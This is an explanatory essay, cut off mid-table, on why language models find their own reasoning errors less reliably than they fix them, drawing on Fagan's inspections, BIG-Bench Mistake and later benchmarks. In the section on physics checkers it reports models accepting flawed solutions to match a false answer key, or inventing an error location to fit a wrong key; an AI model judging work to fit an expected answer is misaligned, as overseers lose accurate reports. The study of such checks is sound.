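# Why finding errors is harder than fixing them when AI reviews its own work

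## How inspections work and what it means for a model to review itself

In self-review, an AI model checks its own work and corrects the mistakes it finds. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, writes text in response to a prompt, and a user or a program can give that text back to the model and ask it to look for mistakes. Experiments since 2023 have found that models often fix a mistake once someone shows them where it is, but find it much less reliably on their own.

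Software engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Their main method is inspection, a planned reading in which a small team looks for defects in a program or design document and leaves the repairs for later. Engineers also formed beliefs about who should read a document, how many readers it needs, what aids they should have and how fast they should go. Whether those beliefs also hold for AI models matters wherever people rely on a model to check a model's work.

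### One wrong step, three questions

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which Google's PaLM 2 model tries to sort the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity alphabetically. The model writes out its reasoning in five steps, a sequence researchers call a trace. In step 1, it looks up the first letter of each word. In step 2, it puts credulity first and hypochlorite second, leaving the two p-words to be ordered. In step 3, it compares the second letters of the p-words. In step 4, it correctly puts phone before ponderosa, but then gives the whole order as credulity, phone, ponderosa, leaving out hypochlorite.

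Someone reviewing this trace has three tasks. *Detection* is deciding whether the trace contains an error. *Localization* is finding where the error is, in this case step 4. *Correction* is working out what step 4 should contain instead, in this case credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

In step 5 of the example, the model's final answer has hypochlorite back in its proper place, so the answer is right even though the reasoning contains a mistake. Because this can happen, Tyen and colleagues label the answer and the reasoning separately for every trace. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates the same three tasks but says a solution contains an error only if its final answer differs from the correct one. By that definition, the sorting trace contains no error. This is good enough for a user who only wants four words in order, but it is a poor definition for anyone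 who relies on the reasoning itself, such as the reader of a proof or an audit.

A good review has high *recall* and few *false alarms*. Recall is the share of the errors present that the review finds, and a false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. The sorting trace has one error, at step 4, so a reviewer who names that step has a recall of 100 percent. A reviewer who names step 2 instead has a recall of zero and has raised a false alarm. Both measures are needed because a reviewer can get full recall by objecting to all five steps, which raises four false alarms, or avoid false alarms by approving every step, which finds no errors.

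Li had three models solve 500 grade-school maths problems and then asked each whether its wrong solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 flagged 82 percent of its wrong solutions, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10 percent. Because Li asked only about wrong solutions, a model that habitually answered "incorrect" would score very well, so the gap may not reflect a difference in skill at finding errors.

The same experiment does show that the three abilities are distinct. When Li asked the models to check and fix their solutions, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29 percent of them, nearly three times the share it had flagged. GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent, a third of the share it had flagged. Li's explanation for Claude 3 Haiku's result is that a model can fix a solution by accident, by reworking the problem and getting it right without recognizing the mistake. Both models are small and long since overtaken,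 so we can infer little about current models from these percentages. The distinction still holds, though, so a rise in correct answers after self-review does not prove that the model found its errors.

### What happens when a model checks itself

The model first generates a trace and an answer. A user or a program then puts both in a new prompt with the original question and asks the model to verify them. Li's prompt asks it to check each step carefully and to supply a corrected solution if it finds any errors. The model carries out this review by writing a second text based on the text in the prompt.

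Some systems split this single request into parts. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, built a loop with four stages:

1. The model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time, so that every step has a clear boundary.
2. The model, or an outside source that knows the right answer, judges whether the result is correct. If it is, the loop ends.
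3. The model reads back through the numbered steps and names the first wrong one. If it cannot find one, the loop ends there too, with an answer that has failed verification and no known fault.
4. The program deletes everything from the wrong step onward, and the model continues afresh from what is left.

Correction, the last stage, is easier because once the bad step is gone, the model only has to continue from a correct beginning, which is the task it had in the first place. If we cut the sorting trace after step 3, any model that usually sorts words correctly will probably write a good step 4, without having to understand what went wrong before. Localization is harder because the model has to judge a series of steps that each look plausible enough to have been written.

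A wrong location also does damage. If the model points too early, it discards some good steps and redoes them. If it points too late, it keeps the real error and builds on it. Li's data suggest how much damage this can do. When he gave the models the error locations they had named themselves, the correction rate fell from 27 to 16 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 29 to 13 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. (Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek, rose from 5 corrections in 30 to 8.) Experiments that instead supply the true position, called an *oracle location*, measure correction on its own.

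Samanta and colleagues tried their loop on eight models and six sets of reasoning problems. They report a "self-correction lift" of 20 to 40 percent when an outside source told the models which answers were wrong. When the models judged their own answers, the loop still fixed more answers than it broke, but other self-correction methods could break more than they fixed. Answers break when a false alarm leads the model to "repair" something that was right.

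A model can be good at solving problems and still have trouble finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models that do well on maths word problems struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were given the reference solution.

An *oversight pipeline* is a sequence of checks by models, tools or people that AI output passes before anyone relies on it. For example, a coding assistant might write a change, a second model read it, a test suite run it, and a programmer approve it. An error that no stage reports goes unrepaired, however good the models are at fixing errors. An extra stage helps only to the extent that it catches errors the other stages miss. Suppose two checks each catch 80 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 4 errors in 100 get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing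 and 20 in 100 get through.

### Fagan's inspection procedure

Michael Fagan came to software from hardware engineering. He recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) that an error in the silicon meant scrapping the part. He had set teams of engineers to examine hardware designs after testing, and they found many defects that the tests had missed. In 1971 he moved to software development at IBM and tried the same approach, despite some ridicule from colleagues. He published the method in 1976, after more than three years of trials.

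The procedure in Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) applies at fixed points in a project, chiefly when the detailed design is complete and again when the code first compiles without errors. A good team has four people. The *moderator* runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The *designer* wrote the design, the *coder* turns it into a program, and the *tester* writes or runs the tests. If one person both designed and coded the program, that person takes the designer's role, and a programmer from a similar project sits in as coder. There are five steps:

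1. **Overview.** The designer explains the design to the whole team: its logic, its parts and how they connect. Teams usually skip this step for code, since they know the design by then.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone. Members also study a ranking of the error types that recent inspections have found, and checklists of clues to them.
3. **Inspection.** The team meets, and a reader takes it through the material, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone recognizes an error, the moderator notes it, classifies its type and marks it as major or minor.
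4. **Rework.** The designer or coder fixes the errors on the moderator's list.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that every problem has a resolution. If the rework touched more than five percent of the material, the team meets again and inspects all of it.

The reader paraphrases the material and is normally someone other than its author. At a design inspection, the coder usually does this by describing how he would implement the design. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for companies that wanted to adopt the method, explains that the author's interpretation might unintentionally hide an error. The manual also recommends paraphrasing because it keeps the others alert and lets the author hear whether the text makes sense to somebody else. In the sorting trace, a person who had to restate step 4 aloud as "so the order of our four words is..." would find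 only three words to list.

Fagan thought people needed teaching and prompting to find errors, and that a manager's request was not enough. Inspectors were therefore given checklists based on errors found in earlier inspections. Typical questions are whether the program tests the right variable and whether every counter starts at the correct value. The lists sort errors into missing, wrong and extra. According to the manual, most problems at detailed design inspections are omissions, as is the lost hypochlorite.

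Meetings last no more than two hours because Fagan observed that most teams find fewer errors after that. He also observed that they recover after doing other work for a while, so he allowed two meetings a day. The process still takes a lot of time. For systems software, the code that runs the computer itself, he estimated that the whole cycle takes a team of four a total of 90 to 100 person-hours.

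### Finding without fixing

The most important rule of the meeting is that the team is there "just to find errors", in Fagan's words, and must not hunt for solutions. If the remedy is obvious, the moderator writes it down and the meeting moves on. The team stops discussing a question as soon as it recognizes an error. Fagan argues that a team works best with one objective at a time, so the five steps separate education, finding errors and fixing them.

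Fagan still insisted a quarter of a century later that an inspection meeting should only look for defects. In his history of the method, he writes that experiments had shown a significant loss in detection when a meeting had even one additional aim. He gives no figures, and by then he had a business built on the method, so his claim counts only as an experienced practitioner's testimony. Other organizations have nonetheless kept the rule. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* limits the meeting to finding, classifying and recording defects, and moves solutions to an optional "third hour", which the author can request.

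Unlike Fagan's inspections, the usual way of asking a model to review itself combines finding errors with fixing them. The model receives its own work in a single prompt, with instructions to look for errors and supply a corrected version. Samanta and colleagues' loop is closer to Fagan's arrangement because it puts finding and fixing in separate stages, though the same model still does both.

### What the IBM figures are worth

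Fagan measured inspections by their "error detection efficiency", which is the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the total number in the product before the inspection, times 100. This is recall expressed as a percentage. A team can use it to estimate how many errors remain. If its inspections find about half of all errors and one has just found ten, about ten remain.

Fagan's best-known figure for the share of errors found by inspection is 82 percent. It comes from one COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, written by two programmers in 1975, with eight modules and 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later work up to the acceptance test found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so inspections found 38 of the 46. This total leaves out any errors still undetected after six months,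 so the true recall can only be 82 percent or lower. Elsewhere in the paper, Fagan mentions a systems project in which the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

The other figure comes from comparing inspections with walk-throughs, the less formal reviews that IBM teams had used until then, in which the author usually runs the meeting. IBM inspected one piece of an operating system, the work of three designers and 13 programmers. In equivalent later testing, it had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than a comparable piece that had gone through walk-throughs. The company's manual calls this a controlled experiment, but different people built the two pieces, which may have differed in how many errors they contained to begin with. IBM did not repeat the error comparison. It did repeat the productivity measurement once inspections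 had become routine, to check that the programmers had not simply worked harder because someone was watching. The productivity gain was 22 percent, compared with 23 percent in the original sample.

Both numbers come from very small samples at a company that was promoting the method. Fagan warned that his IBM data were illustrations and might not represent other situations. The numbers are decent evidence that careful group reading catches a large share of errors, but they don't show whether this was due to the outside reader, the number of people, the checklists or the pace.

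### Reading and testing

Inspection is an alternative to the more familiar way of finding errors, which is to run the program and see what happens. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's syllabus for professional testers, *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), distinguishes a *defect*, the flaw in the code, from a *failure*, the misbehaviour it may cause. A failed test exposes a failure. In the terms used above, this is detection without localization, so someone still has to reproduce the failure and trace it back to the defect before fixing it. A reader who spots the defect in the code has done both and can go straight to the fix.

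In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, Vallespir and Nichols (2016) give some idea of the difference in effort. They analysed logs from 92 engineers on a training course, who recorded every defect and the minutes they spent on it. The engineers reviewed their own designs and code before running unit tests, which exercise one small part of a program.

| Phase | Finding and fixing a design defect (minutes) | Finding and fixing a coding defect (minutes) | All time spent in the phase, per defect removed (minutes) |
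|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | 5.3 | – | 41.8 |
| Code review | 4.2 | 1.9 | 27.7 |
| Unit test | 23.0 | 14.4 | 38.9 |

In the first two columns, reading looks five to seven times faster than testing. This is partly because the course counts the time to find a defect in a review as zero, since a reader finds it directly, so these columns leave out the hours of reading. The last column includes those hours, and there design review takes slightly longer per defect than testing. Reading avoids the search for a defect after a failure, but the reader has to search for it beforehand. The comparison is also weak because, as Vallespir and Nichols point out, each row covers different defects, and those that survive until testing may be harder.

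Neither method replaces the other. ASTQB's *Static Testing*, training material from the American testing board, notes that some types of defect can only be found by reading and others only by running the program. The ISTQB syllabus repeats an old warning that testing can show that a program has defects but can never show that it has none. In the sorting trace, for example, a test that compared the model's final answer with the correct one would pass, and only someone who read step 4 would learn that the reasoning had lost a word.

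Models face both situations. When a coding assistant's program fails a test, the failure shows that something is wrong, and the assistant has to find out where. The models in Samanta and colleagues' experiment were in the same position when an outside source marked their answers wrong. A model that checks an essay, a plan or a proof with no test to run can look for errors only by reading.

### Four claims about reviewers

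Researchers later proposed many changes to Fagan's process. *State-of-the-art* (2002), a review of 25 years of inspection research, reports that they had done some empirical testing of most of these proposals. Four claims from this research apply to models almost unchanged.

- *Authors miss their own errors.* On this view, whoever produced a piece of work finds fewer of its errors than another equally able reader would. Call it author blindness. It is why IBM gave the reading to someone else, and Vallespir and Nichols likewise warn that programmers who review too soon may see what they expect to see. For a model, the remedy could be *fresh-context review*, in a new session without the conversation that produced the work, or *cross-model review*, by a different model.
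- *Different reviewers find different errors.* IBM's manual goes further and holds that a group in a meeting finds more than its members would find separately. The counterpart for AI is a second model, or a second run of the same one.
- *Checklists help.* A reviewer with a list of likely errors should find more than one who has only the instruction to look carefully. A prompt can hold such a list as easily as a sheet of paper can.
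- *Slow reading finds more.* Fagan planned for about 150 lines of systems code an hour in the meeting. A model has no comparable reading speed, so the nearest equivalent is the amount of computation it spends on each page or each line of code.

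## BIG-Bench Mistake: testing finding and fixing separately

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after criticizing and rewriting their first attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this still happened when a model relied only on its own judgement. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer and report any problems, then asked the question again with the review attached. The answers got worse in nearly all their tests.

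GPT-4 solved 95.5 percent of a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5 percent after one review and 89 percent after two, a net loss of 13 right answers. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62 percent to 36.5. GPT-3.5 hardly changed on maths, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it dropped from 76 percent to 38 after a single review. Huang's team suggests that the wrong options in that test look relevant enough for a model to switch to one when asked to reconsider.

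Llama 2 scored between 43.5 and 58 percent on maths after its first review, depending on which of three wordings of the review prompt was used, but never reached its original 62 percent. With the best of the three prompts, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer answer right out of 200, a change too small to show harm or benefit.

Earlier experiments had looked better because the researchers used the answer key. A program checked each answer against the key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right, so review could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the key in the same way, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent and GPT-3.5's from 75.9 to 84.3. In one writing task, the reported gain came from a revision prompt that explained the task better than the first prompt had. With a clearer first prompt the model scored 81.8, and self-review then lowered its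 score to 75.1. Having copies of a model criticise each other worked little better. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated maths problems scored 83 percent using nine responses in all, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.

Huang's team concludes that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only final answers, so a model that finds its mistake but fails to fix it would get the same score as one that never finds it.

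### Traces with a known first error

Tyen and colleagues tested localization and correction separately. The sorting trace with the lost word comes from their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, which holds 2,186 traces that PaLM 2 wrote on five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of open brackets in the right order (known as Dyck languages). They picked puzzles that PaLM 2 was bad at, so the traces would contain plenty of errors, and whose steps anyone can check.

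For four of the puzzles, at least three people read each trace one step at a time and stopped at the first wrong step. They stopped there because a later step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, which makes it unclear whether to call the later step wrong. The readers almost always agreed, scoring between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The bracket traces were regular enough for a program to label most of them.

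The traces are not a typical sample of PaLM 2's work. For each of the four puzzles that people labelled, 255 traces end in a wrong answer and only 45 in a right one. The right answers often came with bad reasoning too. In logical deduction, the labellers found a mistake in 294 of the 300 traces, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers followed a faulty step.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each trace or say that there was none. Each model was first shown three worked examples, and only the exact step counted as correct. Tyen's team tested three methods. The model either saw the whole trace and answered once, answered yes or no for each step in turn, or reasoned at length about each step before judging it. GPT-4 had the best overall result, 52.9 percent, when it answered yes or no for each step. PaLM 2 reached about 25 percent and GPT-3.5 about 15 percent.

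The averages hide large differences between tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned at length about each step, it correctly located the mistake in 91 percent of the object-tracking traces but only 10 percent of the logical deduction traces. The human readers agreed so often that a typical reader would have scored close to 100 percent against their majority verdict, which serves as the answer key. They had detailed guidelines but no special expertise.

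Author blindness cannot explain the low scores, since four of the five models were reading another model's work. Difficulty locating the exact step does not fully explain them either. Tyen's team also checked how well a model's report of a mistake at any step predicted a wrong final answer. On their measure, calling every answer wrong scores 78 out of 100. GPT-4, judging step by step, did hardly better, scoring between 76 and 86 depending on the puzzle.

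### Restarting from the wrong step

To test correction on its own, Tyen's team gave PaLM 2 the benefit of the human labels. The procedure, which they call backtracking, works like this:

1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the likeliest continuation every time.
2. A program looks up the first wrong step in the labels. If the trace has no mistake, the program leaves it alone.
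3. The program deletes the wrong step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, which lets in some chance variation.
4. If the new step is identical to the old one, PaLM 2 tries again, up to eight times.
5. PaLM 2 writes the rest of the trace at temperature 0.

Nobody tells the model that it made a mistake. It gets the correct steps before the mistake and continues from there, while a program discards any new step that repeats the original one. For comparison, the team ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations.

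| Puzzle | Average steps | Wrong answers repaired, oracle location (%) | Wrong answers repaired, random location (%) | Right answers spoiled, oracle location (%) | Right answers spoiled, random location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Object tracking | 5.4 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
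| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

With oracle locations, PaLM 2 corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 5 to 22 percent with random locations. The location matters most for the bracket puzzles, where a random guess among two dozen steps rarely hits the right one. But part of the gain comes from simply trying again. In logical deduction, restarting from random locations corrected more than half as many wrong answers as using oracle locations did.

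The paper's title says that models "can correct" errors once they know the location, which in these results means partial success. Localization was a bottleneck, but even with the exact location, between 56 and 82 percent of wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 had only one restart per trace and could make a new mistake further on, and it was already bad at these puzzles.

### When a review lowers accuracy

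The last two columns of the table matter as much as the repairs because a trace can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and restarting it from that step may then lead to a wrong one. Whether a review improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how many answers were already right.

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right. A review spoils a share *l* of the right answers and repairs a share *g* of the wrong ones. Then:

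new accuracy = *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

In object tracking, *l* was 6.67 percent and *g* was 43.92 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent would rise to 0.5 × 0.9333 + 0.5 × 0.4392, or 68.6 percent. A model that starts at 99 percent would fall to 0.99 × 0.9333 + 0.01 × 0.4392, or 92.8 percent. Gains and losses cancel when *a* equals *g*/(*g* + *l*), about 87 percent here. A model that starts above that does better to leave its answers alone, even with perfect information about where the mistakes are.

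The break-even of 87 percent is uncertain because *l* is estimated from 45 traces, of which the procedure spoiled three. If it had spoiled one, the break-even would be 95 percent, and if it had spoiled six, 77 percent.

The formula also explains the results with GPT-4. The model began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so a review that fixed all nine would still have lowered its score if it spoiled ten of the right ones, about 5 percent. With the answer key, *l* is zero and every repair is a gain. A strong model checking its own work must therefore keep false alarms very rare before skill at repair matters.

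Tyen's team also tested how accurate the locations have to be by replacing some of the true ones with random wrong ones. They concluded that backtracking becomes effective when about 60 to 70 percent of the locations are right. GPT-4 fell short of this at 52.9 percent. So did a small version of PaLM 2 that they trained to find mistakes in four of the puzzles and then tested on the fifth. It beat the larger PaLM 2, which had no such training, on four of the five puzzles but never got above 38 percent. Their threshold comes from comparing *g* with *l* directly, but equal values cancel out only for a model that starts with 50 percent of its answers right, so a more accurate model would need more accurate locations.

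### Why the search is harder than the repair

A reviewer of a 20-step trace must choose among 21 verdicts, one for each step and one for "no error", and nothing in the trace marks the right one.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency often comes later than the step that caused it. In the sorting trace, step 4 loses "hypochlorite", but a reviewer might well object to step 5, where the word suddenly reappears. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports a similar pattern when models review students' work. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, but for calculation slips they erred about equally toward earlier and later steps.

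False alarms are a further problem because they add up across steps. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a sound step with probability *f*, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it passes a correct trace of *n* steps with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, a correct 20-step trace passes only 54 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of such traces, the reviewer could raise only about one false alarm per 390 steps. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a model that accepts one step of an argument is likely to accept the next, so the effect may be milder.

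As Tyen and colleagues went from asking one question about each trace to having the models reason at length about every step, the models reported mistakes in many more of the traces that had none. They guess that each extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

This problem has shrunk for the best current models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions to hard physics questions. In one version of the test, the models saw and judged each solution one step at a time. DeepSeek's V4 Flash raised at least one false alarm on about 82 percent of the flawless solutions, but Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on only 3 percent. For a ten-step solution, Fable 5's rate would be about one false alarm in 300 steps. But on average, the eight models located fewer errors this way than when they saw the whole solution (20 percent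 against 26), perhaps because they could not see what a step led to.

Giving the reviewer an oracle location removes nearly all of this work, leaving only one good step to write. The location shows that there is an error, where it is, and that everything before it is sound. The reviewer also doesn't see traces that have no error.

### Giving the checker more to go on

A worked solution should help a model a great deal if its trouble is telling right steps from wrong ones. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* tested this on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems. The models were told that each solution contained an error and had to find the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it 54 percent of the time without the reference solution and 64 percent with it, while random guessing would have scored 18 percent. On harder problems, the reference raised GPT-4o's score from 39 percent to 44 percent.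 But it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which is specially trained in mathematics, from 45 percent to 30 percent on the grade-school problems.

Finding the error is hard partly because a student may use a different method from the reference solution, so the steps do not line up. Most models improved when they first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, but the best score on the harder problems was still only 51 percent. Whether a model could solve a problem itself was almost unrelated to whether it found the error. This supports the view of Tyen's team that finding errors is a separate skill, using more natural material than word-sorting and bracket tasks.

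Li's experiment provides little evidence about how much correct error locations help, so it does not clearly contradict the backtracking results. Location hints lowered the correction rate for two of his three models, but the models had produced those hints themselves, and many were probably wrong. The third model, DeepSeek, improved by an amount small enough to be chance.

Li also found that DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors without hints. He explains that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips, so their remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty logic, which are harder to fix. This may be right, but the models themselves classified the errors, and DeepSeek had only 30. A simpler reason for caution with strong models is that a few new errors can cancel the gain. DeepSeek began with 470 right answers out of 500 and fixed five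 of the wrong ones, so spoiling five right answers, about 1 percent of the 470, would have left its score unchanged. Li tested the reviews only on wrong solutions, so we don't know how many right ones they would have spoiled.

Samanta and colleagues report the most encouraging results on localization. Their loop makes a model write its reasoning in separate steps and later restart from the step it marks as wrong. When the models had information that an answer was wrong, they picked the first wrong step or an earlier one in about 65 percent of cases. Larger models were more precise. Restarting from error-free steps led to a right answer two to four times as often as restarting with the error kept in. However, the reference locations came from three stronger models rather than ground truth, and all three agreed on the exact step only 51 percent of the time.

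Larger models, however, were not consistently better at judging whether their own answers were right. A single self-check flagged 68 percent of the wrong answers but also 33 percent of the right ones. When the loop revised the answers this check flagged, it spoiled 10.9 percent of the right answers and repaired 6.2 percent of the wrong ones. By the break-even formula, such a loop helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 36 percent. Samanta's team also tried running nine checks and revising an answer only if all nine flagged it. This prevented most false alarms but caught only 35 percent of wrong answers, and the loop still spoiled more than it repaired.

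A rule for when to give up kept the loop from failing. If the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a wrong step, or if it used up all its attempts, the program went back to the original answer. In effect, the program treated a failed search for an error as evidence that there was none.

Models that read clinical notes show a similar split between two skills. They can often locate where an error would be, but often can't tell whether there is one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without. On one English set, the evidence the models cited in the faulty notes overlapped with the actual error 87 percent of the time. Yet they often said that both notes in a pair contained an error, and in many of those cases they pointed to the relevant sentence in both.

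### Step-level benchmarks and current models

BIG-Bench Mistake has had many successors, most of them in mathematics. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a model must likewise find the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. Errors include missing justifications as well as wrong calculations and invalid deductions. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark's 3,400 cases come mostly from competition problems, and people labelled the errors.

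Models have improved a lot on this test. *LSR-Ben* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 73 out of 100 in its fast mode and 80 in its slow one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and a checker that approves everything gets zero. High scores on familiar problems evidently do not carry over to new ones, since the same model averaged only 50 and 59 on LSR-Ben's own problems, which cover nine areas of logic and science.

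The same thing happens with harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, all written by leading models of the time. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in these solutions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*, compared with 58 on *ProcessBench*. The weaker checkers failed in the same way, by approving nearly every step. Even one of the stronger open models, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step that made a general claim after proving it for a single input.

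GPT-5 was the best checker, scoring 89.7 at judging whether a solution contained any error and 70.6 at naming the first wrong step. A checker that approved everything would score 50 on both. Part of the gap between GPT-5's two scores comes from how Pandit and colleagues asked the question. When GPT-5 judged every step and the researchers took the first one it marked as wrong, its score for locating the error rose to 76.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained even more from this method, but results for weaker models were mixed.

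The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which Pandit's team offers as grounds for optimism. This is a low standard, because a checker that approves every step would agree with the experts on all the correct ones and so match the share the model had written correctly, without finding a single error.

A model can locate an error without understanding it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that identified the faulty step in a handshake problem but misunderstood what was wrong with it, and changed the answer to 22 when the correct answer was 12. The paper's test therefore counts a location only if the model can also produce a working correction.

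Scores are even lower outside mathematics. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the decisive mistake in failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. GPT-5.5 identified the correct step 45 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 percent on repeated runs of the test. The models knew that every agent run had failed, but they saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some evidence may have been missing. The best method without a language model scored 21 percent.

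The physics test by Yeadon and colleagues is the closest current equivalent to Tyen's experiment. Three frontier models wrote the solutions, with no planted errors. Fable 5, the best of the eight checkers, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and raised false alarms on only 4 percent of the flawless ones. That is far better than GPT-4 did in 2023 on much simpler puzzles. On average, though, the eight checkers, several of them small or old, located the error exactly only 26 percent of the time.

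Human experts would not have scored 100 percent on this test either. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step. Tyen's readers had agreed almost perfectly because their puzzles were unambiguous. In real scientific reasoning, it can be debatable which of two neighbouring steps is the first wrong one. On the 19 solutions where every source of labels picked the same step, the checkers' average rose to 38 percent, though these errors were probably also the easiest to see. Unclear labels therefore explain some of the failures to locate errors, but not most of them.

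Yeadon's team also gave the checkers the correct final answer. This greatly improved detection when a solution ended in a wrong answer, because the checker only had to compare the two. It did not help with the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. The team then tried a false answer key, presenting a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of these flawed solutions that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83 percent to 19 percent. Without a key, seven checkers had found the exact wrong step in a total of 177 cases. With the false key, they accepted the solution as correct in 98 of those cases.

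Conversely, when given a wrong key for a flawless solution, the checkers reported many more errors, and 83 percent of the additional reports placed the error in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. The checkers had inferred that there must be an error and then picked a step to fit. Mistaken keys are common enough for this to matter in practice. Yeadon's team closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the public benchmark they drew on, and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically unsound.

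## Do people miss errors in their own work? Proofreading experiments and programmers' self-reviews

IBM based its inspection procedure on the assumption that authors tend to miss errors in their own work, and a model that reviews its own work may have the same weakness. Psychologists have tested this idea on people through proofreading, where they can plant a known number of errors and count how many a reader finds.

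### Proofreading one's own essay

In 1993, the psychologists Daneman and Stainton had students spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and then proofread one essay each, as Burgoyne (2019) recounts in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*. One group of ten read their own. Another group read a fellow student's essay after going through a clean copy of it three times, and the rest read a fellow student's essay they had never seen. The researchers had added 24 errors to each essay and told the students so. Half the errors were misspellings and half were real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life".

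Twenty minutes after writing, the students found about 70 percent of the errors in their own essays. Those with an unfamiliar essay found about 83 percent, and those who had read a clean copy first found about 90 percent. These rates are calculated from the gaps Burgoyne reports between the groups and are accurate to within a point or so. The 13-point gap between own and unfamiliar essays, about three errors out of 24, is the relevant one for author blindness, because a colleague who checks a document has usually not read it before.

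Daneman and Stainton then repeated the test with groups of 20 and a delay of two weeks. This time the students did as well on their own essays as others did on a familiar essay by someone else. Having written the text was evidently no handicap in itself, so they attributed the problem to knowing it too well. On their account, a writer who has just finished an essay remembers it in such detail that they need only an occasional word to recall the rest of the sentence, and they hardly look at the other words. Someone who wrote about "student life" twenty minutes ago expects the word "life" and reads it even if the page has "like".

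Milder familiarity with a text seems to help. *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. One explanation is that readers who already understand a passage can give more attention to its words. Burgoyne describes an experiment in which familiarity also helped people notice "sail" for "sale", an error they could catch only by following the meaning.

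However, *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* calls the evidence on familiarity contradictory. In one experiment it reviews, people were less likely to detect errors the more familiar they were with a text, perhaps because they had studied whole essays but proofread only excerpted sentences. In another set of experiments, familiarity helped people who had typed out a passage but not people who had used its content to write their own essay. This partly fits Daneman and Stainton's account, because composing the text removed the benefit of familiarity, but it did not make people worse at proofreading than readers who had not seen the text before.

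### A repeat with an eye tracker

Burgoyne tried to reproduce the 1993 result while recording where people looked. In his first experiment, 63 students typed an essay of about 500 words and then took a reading test. Meanwhile, an experimenter corrected the mistakes in the essays and a program added 20 new ones. Each student proofread either their own essay or a partner's, and most came back a week later to read the other one. In a second experiment, with 100 students, half spent five minutes memorizing the essay before proofreading it.

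| Experiment | Own essay (% of errors found) | Own essay, memorized | Another's essay, unfamiliar | Another's essay, studied first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, after 20 minutes | about 70 | – | about 83 | about 90 |
| 2019, first experiment, same day | 88.6 | – | 83.3 | – |
| 2019, first experiment, after a week | 84.1 | – | 87.7 | – |
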